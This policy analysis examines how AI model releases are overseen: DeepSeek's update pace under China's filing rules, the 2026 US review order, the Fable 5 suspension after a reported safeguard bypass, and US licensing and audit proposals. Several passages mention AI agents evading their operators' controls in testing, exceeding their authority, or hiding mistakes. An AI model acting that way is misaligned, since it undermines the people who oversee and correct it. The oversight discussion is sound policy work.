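Customers received many of these upgrades without having to do anything. Developers requested DeepSeek's general chat model by the name "deepseek-chat". Between May 2024 and April 2026, DeepSeek pointed that name to 11 models in turn, from V2-0517 to V4-Flash, so an app that used it throughout would have had its model replaced ten times.

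The Measures require providers to file changes as well as new services. The Guangzhou guide repeats this duty but doesn't explain which changes count, or whether a new version must wait for approval. The national standard requires a company to organise its own safety assessment again after an "important" update and to keep the records. Its definitions don't say what makes an update important, and it doesn't clearly require the company to finish the assessment before customers get the new version.

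DeepSeek's release of V4-Flash on 31 July 2026 shows why the definition matters. The model had the same structure and size as the preview, and DeepSeek redid only the post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's skills and behaviour. Yet DeepSeek reported that it scored far higher than the preview of V4-Pro, the larger model in the family. The release would have counted as a minor update under a rule based on size or structure.

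The changelog doesn't mention filing, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek notified the regulator of these upgrades or asked permission first. The national figures offer a better clue. CAC reported only one changed filing in September and October 2026, when its list already had more than 1,100 services. If a tenth of those services had replaced their model in those two months, and each replacement had led to a published change, CAC would have reported about 110 changes.

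Most upgrades therefore probably go ahead without a published change to the filing. Companies might file large upgrades as new services, or report changes that CAC doesn't publish. They do return to the regulator when they extend a service to new devices. According to a November 2026 headline on Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), Apple had completed a filing to add tablets and laptops to Apple Intelligence.

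### Open weights

DeepSeek also lets people download many of its models and run them on their own computers. When it released V3.1-Terminus in September 2025, DeepSeek updated its app, website and API and offered the weights in the same announcement.

The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so publishing weights alone appears to fall outside them. The duty to file begins when somebody uses the weights to run a public service there. Mondaq says a company that hosts an unfiled open model and offers it under its own name would usually need a national filing. Sabio says any independently deployed model needs one. On that reading, if 20 companies ran the same DeepSeek model on their own servers, the authorities would have to review it 20 times.

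This arrangement suits rules about content, because each company controls the filters on its own service. It does much less to limit dangerous capabilities. Someone inside or outside China who wants to use a model for a cyberattack can download it and run it without offering a service to anyone.

### Why registration has kept pace with releases

There is too little evidence to attribute DeepSeek's release pace to fast reviews. The growing number of filings shows that the authorities can process more applications, but each one could still take months. A slow review would also delay DeepSeek's releases only slightly if the company needed one only to launch a service and could upgrade the model freely afterwards.

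The better explanation is that the filing applies to the service, so the regulator doesn't have to fully review every new version. California's permits similarly let Waymo change its driving software within an approved area. Local registration saves more work, because hundreds of apps can rely on a model that the CAC has already reviewed. The public still gets some protection, because a service must display its model's name and filing number, and the authorities know which company to contact when something goes wrong.

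The narrow questions also speed up testing, because a company can reuse most of its question bank for each version and software can do much of the checking. If a person needed one minute per answer, checking the 1,600 answers in the manual samples would take about 27 hours, or less than four working days. Tests of dangerous skills take much longer, and the EU's Code of Practice suggests giving outside evaluators at least 20 business days.

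CSET's less flattering explanation is that companies may not follow the stricter parts of the standard at all. It says it is unclear whether those parts can be enforced given "the cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration in the Chinese AI industry". Without inspection results from the authorities, it is hard to know how many companies repeat their tests after an upgrade.

CAC could easily close part of the gap by requiring companies to submit new content test results before each important upgrade. Requiring the same for tests of dangerous capabilities would be much harder. At DeepSeek's average pace, 20 business days of testing would take up about 55% of the time between releases.

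## US government review of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026

No US federal law requires a company to get approval before releasing a frontier model, though China normally requires it before a company offers its own chatbot to the public. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models and disclaimed any power to license them. But later that month, his administration made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 three days after its release and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which reached the public 13 days late.

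### From a 90-day draft to a 30-day window

The administration had taken a hands-off approach to AI until April 2026, when Anthropic announced an early version of Mythos. The model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. That spring, officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible executive order. An early draft would reportedly have made review mandatory.

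By May the review had become voluntary, and companies and officials were arguing about its length. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes a leaked draft that asked developers to give the government access up to 90 days before wider release. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reports that some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it, saying it "could've been a blocker" when the United States was ahead of China.

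On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, with a window of up to 30 days.

### How the review window works

The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments until 1 August to set up a process with four steps:

1. Government agencies develop a classified benchmark of how capable AI models are in cybersecurity. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models".
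2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before the partners get the model, so the government's review would start earlier than one timed to public release, as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). If a developer planned to release a model to the public on 1 March 2027 and to its partners two weeks earlier, the partners would get it on 15 February and the government could have it from 16 January, 44 days before the public. That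 is 90% of a typical seven-week lead, although the developer could do much of its own testing during that time. The law firm Skadden advises developers in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

The order creates a review window, but it doesn't require the government to reach a verdict, and a developer doesn't need a favourable one to go ahead. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order also gives developers no rights enforceable in court.

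The benchmark covers only cybersecurity. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that often exceeded its authority, would not be a covered frontier model unless it was also good enough at hacking.

### What the order leaves undefined

The order does not define "covered frontier model" or "trusted partner", and because the benchmark is classified, the public may never learn the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, adds that the order relies on existing budgets and does not make clear what resources the agencies will have for technical work such as benchmarking.

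The order also doesn't mention point releases. The threshold depends on what a model can do, so a cheaper model or a minor update could presumably qualify if it scored high enough. But a developer whose flagship had already been reviewed would not know whether its next version needed another 30 days. Many point releases also go straight to the public without a partner stage, so it is unclear when their 30 days would begin.

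The government's workload depends heavily on whether each release needs its own review. OpenAI and Anthropic had 19 main release dates between them in the 285 days from 5 February to 17 November 2026. If each release had needed a 30-day review, an average of two reviews would have been under way at any time for these two companies alone. A rule like the EU's exception for "similarly safe" models would reduce the number of reviews, but the order has no such exception.

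It also does not require the developer to hand over the final version. The developer may still be training the model or adjusting its safeguards thirty days before the partners get it.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order and well before the agencies had to finish the review process. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

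Researchers had reportedly found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, raising concern that people could use it to reach Mythos's hacking skills, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that this justified a shutdown. The company said that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a demonstration of the method and found that it exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that no frontier developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone, because no developer can make safeguards that are impossible to bypass.

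Comparing Fable 5 with other models is the right test, because withdrawing it would have protected nobody if an attacker could get the same help from GPT-5.5. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the first uses of a bypass may not reveal the worst ones. Each new model can also look acceptable next to the last one while the risk from all of them rises.

Even if the danger was serious, the directive was a poor way to deal with it. An export control restricts access only for foreigners, but an American criminal could have used the same bypass. The directive protected the public from domestic misuse only because Anthropic could not comply without shutting out everyone.

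By 27 June the government had let Anthropic restore some access to Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). DW describes the recipients as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. The Next Web reports that in exchange, Anthropic promised to search for security weaknesses and fix them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to contribute to standards for later models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, and Anthropic capped its use at half of the normal weekly limits for the first week.

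It isn't clear how much safer Fable 5 was when it came back. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that neither side explained what technical or policy changes had satisfied the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which is how an official would describe a licence.

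### Why the disclaimer didn't prevent the shutdown

Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully create a permit system without authority from an existing or new law passed by Congress. It expected the courts to block any attempt without that authority.

The Commerce Department instead used an existing power, issuing a directive that cited national security authorities and did not depend on the June order. The order's disclaimer applies only to the section that sets up the voluntary review. The government can therefore promise not to license models and still take one off the market. Export controls were also quicker than any licensing procedure. Anthropic got no hearing first and announced the shutdown the same day.

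The suspension confirms that a developer can withdraw a model from its own servers almost at once. It also shows how a withdrawal can disrupt customers. By Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people were already using the model. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that universities, health systems and banks build services on frontier models, and that they discovered without warning that the government could cut off an important supplier.

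### GPT-5.6's limited preview

OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 generally available on 26 June. Instead, at the government's request, it released the model that day to a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's announcement, which says the company had previewed its plans and the model's capabilities to the government. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model publicly the next day.

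OpenAI agreed to the request but evidently did not want limited previews to become the default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company was working towards general availability "as fast as we can".

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Three days after public release | Before public release |
| Method | Export control directive | Request |
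| Who could use the model at first | Nobody outside Anthropic | A small group of partners |
| Time without general access | 19 days | 13 days |
| Share of a seven-week lead | 39% | 27% |
| How it ended | The government lifted the controls after Anthropic made security commitments | The government cleared a broad launch |

Neither case followed the procedure in the executive order, because the agencies had not finished designing that procedure. The GPT-5.6 review also didn't fit the order's text. The 30-day window ends when trusted partners get the model, and the order doesn't provide for any further wait before public release, but OpenAI's partners already had GPT-5.6 while the government was deciding whether everyone else could have it.

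It is unclear how voluntary OpenAI's decision was. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier was an implicit threat. This is plausible, since a developer that refused could expect the same treatment. But OpenAI had been discussing early access with the government for months and might have agreed anyway to avoid a quarrel over one fortnight.

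### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by early August, roughly on time, and invited companies to discuss it on 4 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It did not publish the document. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it.

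The secrecy favours large developers. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. A company that has read the rules can schedule its tests and releases around them, while a smaller competitor that hasn't seen them would have to ask the government whether they apply to it.

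The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) discussed it in *The Many Open Questions*. There has been no sign of publication since. One question Conner raises is whether participating developers may still share their models with foreign governments. If they can't, reviewers would lose the help of the UK AI Security Institute, which tested Fable's safeguards before its launch.

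OpenAI and Anthropic have released at least a dozen models since August, including GPT-6 Astra in September and Fable 5.2 in November. No public record shows which of these the government reviewed, how long the reviews took, or whether it asked for changes. None seems to have been publicly suspended as Fable 5 was. This could mean that the framework is working smoothly, or that the government has reviewed few models.

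The government has been more open about accidents before release. In October the NSA and two other agencies issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents get around their operators' controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices include notifying the government and confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work. They don't include a standard for when a model is safe enough to release. In December officials were setting dates for a separate voluntary accord, under which companies will hire outside auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

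### Who would do the testing

CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, is small and unsettled. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Sexton put CAISI's allocation at $15 million. Either amount is little money for testing models from several of the world's richest companies.

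The office has also lost two directors. The administration fired one within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute now runs it as well. De Mooy writes that, within days of the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope this will bring the centre more money and influence. Critics worry that officials will alter or bury findings that the industry dislikes.

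The government could do more on cybersecurity than CAISI's budget suggests, because the order puts the NSA in charge of deciding which models are covered. The NSA has far more money than CAISI and many people who know how to break into computers. Their skills are less useful for judging whether a model could help somebody grow a pathogen or would hide its mistakes from its operators, so CAISI and outside organisations would do most of that work.

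OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promoted independent evaluators, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit those evaluators' access or stop using them. The companies would find it harder to dismiss a government office with its own budget.

### What reviewers can do in two to four weeks

The EU's Code of Practice suggests 20 business days for outside evaluators. A 30-day window has about 21 business days, just enough to meet that. The 14 days that some companies wanted would give reviewers ten.

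Reviewers can easily run automated tests within two weeks. These tests are probably enough to decide whether a model crosses a capability threshold, especially if the reviewers have already built them and have scores from earlier models for comparison.

Judging how an AI agent behaves takes longer, because the final result can look right even when the agent did something dangerous along the way. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by the Associated Press, gives the example of an agent that books the correct flight but makes a huge mistake in an earlier step. A reviewer therefore has to examine the whole record. If each record takes half an hour, three people would need about four weeks to review 1,000 of them. Software can do the first pass, but people still have to check a sample of the records it clears.

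Reviewers also can't learn much about rare failures from four weeks of tests. If a model completes 10,000 simulated tasks without exceeding its authority, they can be 95% confident that it exceeds its authority in less than about three of every 10,000 tasks. If customers then give it 10 million tasks a day, a rate just under that limit would still produce nearly 3,000 failures daily.

Fable 5 shows what a short review can miss. In the weeks before its launch, the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get around its safeguards and found no method that worked broadly. The report that led to the suspension reached the government within three days of the launch.

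This doesn't mean the testers did a bad job. Anthropic had said at launch that people would probably find narrow ways around the safeguards, and the testers were mainly looking for something worse. The public also has far more time than any review team. A team of 20 working full time for four weeks has about 3,200 hours. If a model has 100 million users and one in 10,000 spends an hour trying to break it, that adds up to 10,000 hours.

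A longer review before release would help less than its length suggests. Reviewers could instead use the review period to measure dangerous skills and look for broad failures, then keep their access for the first weeks of public use. The June order describes only the period before release, but earlier agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service, gave the government access to major OpenAI and Anthropic models both before and after release.

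### A short delay or unchecked discretion?

The favourable reading of June's events is that the government reviewed two powerful models and did little harm. The delays of 13 and 19 days were short by the standards of other regulators. The median robotaxi application in California took 194 days, and even the FDA's fastest programme aimed for one to two months. Both models reached the public, and customers could use older ones in the meantime. The delays may not have changed the companies' relative positions much, since both lost two to three weeks at nearly the same time.

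The order may also be useful later. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that it rules out a mandatory licence but builds the benchmark that a workable one would need. This is a good argument, because a licensing law would be hard to apply without an agreed way to tell when a model has become dangerous. But the benefit depends on the benchmark being good, which nobody outside the process can check while it remains classified.

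Critics say the administration created a licensing system in which officials decide which models may reach the public and who can use them early, without the usual protections of published criteria, a deadline and an appeal. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank on the right, calls the arrangement "de facto" licensing, as does the Center for American Progress on the left.

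This discretion is easy to abuse. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told The Register that a say in who gets early access could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict and had sued over the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply chain risk. The Center for American Progress imagines the government secretly giving one political party's national committee early access to a new model and refusing it to the other party's committee.

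There isn't much evidence that politics decided either case. The administration restrained OpenAI as well as Anthropic, and it let Fable 5 return in under three weeks despite the lawsuit. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The harsher treatment of Anthropic also has a nonpolitical explanation, since Fable 5, unlike GPT-5.6, was already public.

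The critics' case does not depend on officials having acted in bad faith. The delays were short, but no rule limited them, and Anthropic could not have known on 12 June whether it would wait three weeks or six months. A developer can plan around a fixed 30-day review much more easily than around an open-ended one, even if the open-ended one is usually quicker. The public also cannot tell whether the government removed a real danger or gave way when companies complained.

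### The case for published thresholds and deadlines

De Mooy accepts that governments should review the most capable models before release, but asks for rules that would limit officials' discretion. The first rule she proposes is a public threshold for review. The government could keep its tests secret but publish what triggers a review, as export rules for encryption have long done by listing key lengths in bits. A developer could then predict before training ends whether its model would need a review.

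Training computation is the easiest trigger for review to publish. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. De Mooy warns that computation is only a rough screen, because developers can structure their training to stay under a limit, algorithms become more efficient, and later training can add dangerous skills with little extra computation. She would combine it with tests of those skills and checks for important changes after the first training run. This would also settle when a point release needs a new review.

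Her second proposal is a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model by default. To restrict it any longer, the government would have to name the legal power it was using and give its reasons. Each review would end in one of five ways:

- release;
- release with conditions;
- a limited release;
- a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence;
- a restriction under a named legal authority.

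With automatic release, unexamined models could go on sale if there are too few reviewers, which is a real possibility given CAISI's budget. Letting reviewers impose a fixed delay reduces the problem, as long as they don't use it merely because they are behind. The 30 days should also start only when reviewers receive a version close to the final one, or a developer could use up most of that time with an early version.

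A developer that disagreed with the outcome would get a written explanation, with secret details removed, and could appeal to another government authority. In the Fable 5 case, this would have given Anthropic a formal way to argue that other models could find the same flaws. Appeals would need a short deadline, because one that lasted months would be of little use to a company with a seven-week lead.

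De Mooy also wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. The figures would show whether reviews usually take two weeks or the full 30 days, and whether large developers get answers sooner than small ones, without revealing anything about the tests themselves.

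## Bills and proposals to license frontier developers

Most of the main American proposals for overseeing frontier AI would examine a developer at regular intervals instead of judging each model before its release. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed none of them. Six large AI companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House to hire outside auditors.

### What each proposal would examine

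The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. Under the bill, private auditors called independent verification organisations would assess the biggest developers at least twice a year.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Baker Botts summarises in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a Democratic plan to license AI companies much as the government licenses national banks. In the Third Way memo, Sexton wants every frontier model reviewed before launch.

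| Proposal | What triggers a review | How often | Who judges | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third Way memo | A new frontier model | Before each release, with checks during development and afterwards | CAISI or a licensed private auditor | The reviewer |
| FRONTIER Act | The company's revenue and AI spending | At least every six months | A licensed private auditor | The Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent |
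| Jayapal's charter | Operating as an AI company, or releasing a high-risk system | Every ten years for the company, and before release for each high-risk system | Congress or a new authority for the company, and federal testers for the system | The federal government |
| Anthropic's draft | The company's size | Periodically | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request |
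| White House accord | Signing the accord | No interval announced | An auditor the company hires | Only the company, under the accord itself |

Jayapal's plan is the only one that would license developers in the ordinary sense, meaning that a company could not operate without permission. The FRONTIER Act would license auditors instead. It would also require large developers to register with the Commerce Department each year, but the form covers details such as owners, addresses and contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to refuse registration on safety grounds.

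### Permission for each model

One of the two reviewers Sexton suggests for mandatory vetting is CAISI, which could easily use classified information. That would help if, for example, intelligence agencies knew that a hostile group was already attempting an attack that a new model would make easier. But choosing CAISI would give release decisions to the executive branch, where a president could interfere with them, as critics suspect happened with Fable 5.

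The alternative is to let licensed private auditors decide. They would be more independent of the White House and, Sexton hopes, better at balancing oversight against the commercial need for speed. But they would find it harder to get classified information, and the developers they judged would pay them.

Either reviewer would work with the developer throughout training and after release, which should shorten the final review. But the memo sets no deadline for a decision, and it leaves open whether a cheaper version of an approved model would need its own review. Both omissions matter because whether model-by-model licensing can keep up with releases depends on how many reviews are needed and how long each one takes.

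### Provisional release

None of these proposals describes a provisional licence in detail. Sexton's time-bound decisions and staged releases come closest, but the memo doesn't specify how long the defenders of critical infrastructure would have exclusive access to a model, what evidence the developer would have to provide at the end of that period, or what would happen if the developer failed to provide it.

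A workable licence would need all three terms. For instance, a developer could offer a model to 200 security teams at hospitals and power companies for 30 days. The developer would have to report how often the model exceeded its authority, and would lose permission on day 31 unless the regulator had accepted the report.

The FRONTIER Act's time limits apply to prohibitions. If the government restricts a model and takes no further action, the restriction expires and the model can go back on sale. Under a provisional licence, the permission would expire instead, so the developer would have more reason than the government to finish the work on time.

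### Why examine the company?

The FRONTIER Act is a form of entity-based regulation, in which a company's characteristics determine its duties. The most obvious advantage is a smaller workload. OpenAI's releases in 2026 averaged 32 days apart, so one assessment every six months would replace five or six separate reviews.

An assessor who stays with a company doesn't have to start over with each model, because the company's protection against theft, the quality of its tests, and whether a worried employee can delay a launch change little between releases.

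Examining the company also helps with harm that happens before a model is released, such as the Hugging Face break-in. The FRONTIER Act would require auditors to assess how a developer uses its models internally as well.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation also argues in the bill's favor that it avoids writing detailed technical standards into law. The auditor judges whether a developer's safety framework, if followed, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk. Auditors can change their tests as models change, while Congress might take years to amend a standard.

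### How the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would work

The bill has three tiers, and companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report by the release of each new or substantially modified model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
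| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire an outside auditor each year |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Hire a licensed verification organisation |

The yearly audit and the verifier's assessment cover different things. If a developer's framework promised two weeks of testing for hacking skills, the auditor would check that the testing lasted two weeks, and the verifier would assess whether two weeks was enough.

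The verifier has to judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The FRONTIER Act defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of a kind the act specifies, such as a cyberattack or the release of a biological weapon.

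This test is permissive. A model that would bring $100 billion of benefits a year, with a 1% yearly chance of a $5 trillion disaster, could pass it, because the expected damage is only $50 billion a year. Verifiers would also struggle to estimate either the benefits or the expected damage. Two competent organisations could reach opposite conclusions about the same developer, and the developer would prefer to hire the more optimistic one.

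Each report goes to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer can't privately negotiate the findings before the department sees them. The developer then has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond to any recommendations, and the verifier has seven days to say whether that response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the department a full account and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

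A developer that misses these deadlines faces penalties of up to $1 million a day. The bill doesn't directly penalise a developer that meets every deadline but rejects the verifier's advice, although the Commerce Department could write rules that make some corrections mandatory. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes the verifier model, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

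The verifiers would also take a long time to start work. If Congress passed the bill on 1 February 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 31 July. If the first verifier got its licence three months later, existing developers would have until the end of October 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until April 2029. At the pace of OpenAI's two Astra releases, which came 75 days apart, a developer could release about eleven flagship models before then.

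### When the Commerce Secretary could block a model

A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, including its development and its use inside the company. An order can be narrow, such as withdrawing one tool or cutting off one group of customers. By default, it also covers fine-tuned versions and later models trained substantially on the restricted model's outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by releasing the same system under a new name.

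The first order is provisional and lasts at most 45 days. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary can skip both if the danger is too urgent. The developer can ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving the order, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding based on current facts.

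These limits would have given Anthropic more certainty in June, though not necessarily a faster result. An order served on 12 June would have expired by 27 July, whereas Fable 5 came back on 1 July. The bill also stops courts from reviewing a provisional order until there is a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A developer could therefore lose 45 days, or 92% of a typical seven-week lead, before a judge considered whether the danger was real.

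According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this procedure would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. It might not prevent another sudden export control directive, because it would not cover officials who gave a different reason for acting. An administration could say that it was protecting trade secrets or denying a technology to a foreign military, and a court would then have to decide whether that was the real reason.

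### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft resembles the FRONTIER Act in many respects. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly assess the largest developers and report an imminent risk within 72 hours, and the government could intervene only over dangers of a similar size. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, developers could pay the evaluators directly as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

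The main difference is that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model, and no other federal agency could halt one on its own. This would protect developers from political pressure much better than a hearing in front of the official who issued the order. Courts can act quickly in an emergency, but the government would need evidence that a judge without technical training could follow, and might have only a few days to prepare it.

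Anthropic has a grievance against one administration after the June shutdown and an obvious interest in this design, but it may still have identified a real weakness in the law. Its competitors would get the same protection. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

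I would be wrong to treat the court as the draft's only limit on intervention.

The danger must also be foreseeable and close at hand. A model that made cyberattacks somewhat easier for thousands of criminals might do great damage over a year without any single attack reaching $1 billion, and the government could not use the draft's procedure against it. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap.

### Jayapal's charter

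Jayapal released the National AI Charter Act as a framework on 1 October 2026 but has not yet introduced it as a bill. Broadband Breakfast reports that an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, while a new National AI Charter Authority would decide on smaller companies. Charters would need reapproval every ten years.

A developer that released a flagship model every 75 days would release about 49 under one ten-year charter. Renewal could therefore do little to control individual models, and the plan relies on other checks. Developers would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

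The plan combines a developer licence with separate licences for high-risk models, and the model licences would largely determine how long releases took. The framework would need to define "high-risk" carefully, because the developer licence would save reviewers little time if the term covered every frontier model.

Asking Congress to approve each large company also seems unwise. Legislators have little time to review technical evidence, and approval could depend on which party controlled the chamber that year. The new authority could instead apply published criteria to companies of every size.

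The plan goes far beyond safety testing. Companies could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and would have to give board seats to a union representative and a public-interest advocate. These ideas may have merit, but they would make the charter requirement much harder to pass and would let regulators refuse a charter for many reasons unrelated to whether a model is dangerous.

### The White House accord

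The voluntary accord is the only one of the five arrangements that companies have already agreed to. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment;
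- an internal team that tests whether the controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that tests them independently;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

At a meeting on 3 December, officials and companies set the first target dates. CNA (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies are due to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees meet by then.

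Short deadlines like these are one advantage of a voluntary agreement. But a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, before the auditor had examined anything. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord has no penalties, no supervising agency and no detailed standard for what auditors must test.

The accord could still help prepare for a law. Auditors would learn how to work inside AI companies, and legislators could see what the auditors found difficult before making audits compulsory. For legislators to see this, the companies would have to publish at least a summary of the results, and the schedule announced in December doesn't include a publication date.

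### Where the bills stand

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would have required audits every six months for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and would have ended these requirements after three years. The July bill requires six-monthly assessments only of much larger companies and has no expiry date.

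The bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The November elections changed its prospects by giving Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes.

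The July version would stop states from placing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office names frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. The rewritten version would reportedly override only state laws that are less strict than the federal rules. Developers would then have to plan for both the federal timetable and any stricter state one. This could slow releases, but it would also let states act while Congress debated.

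The rewrite would also require disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. This is a sensible addition to a bill based on six-monthly reports, because such systems could further shorten the time between models.

### An audit in January and a new model in March

Suppose a very large developer gets a favourable assessment on 15 January. On 1 March it finishes training a model that is much better at hacking than its predecessor, and it wants to release the model on 1 April. If fully in force, the three designs below would handle this quite differently.

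| Design | Who looks at the new model | When | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Way's mandatory vetting | CAISI or a licensed auditor | Before release | The reviewer |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, and the verifier if it learns of the change | Possibly in March, otherwise by 15 July | The Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent |
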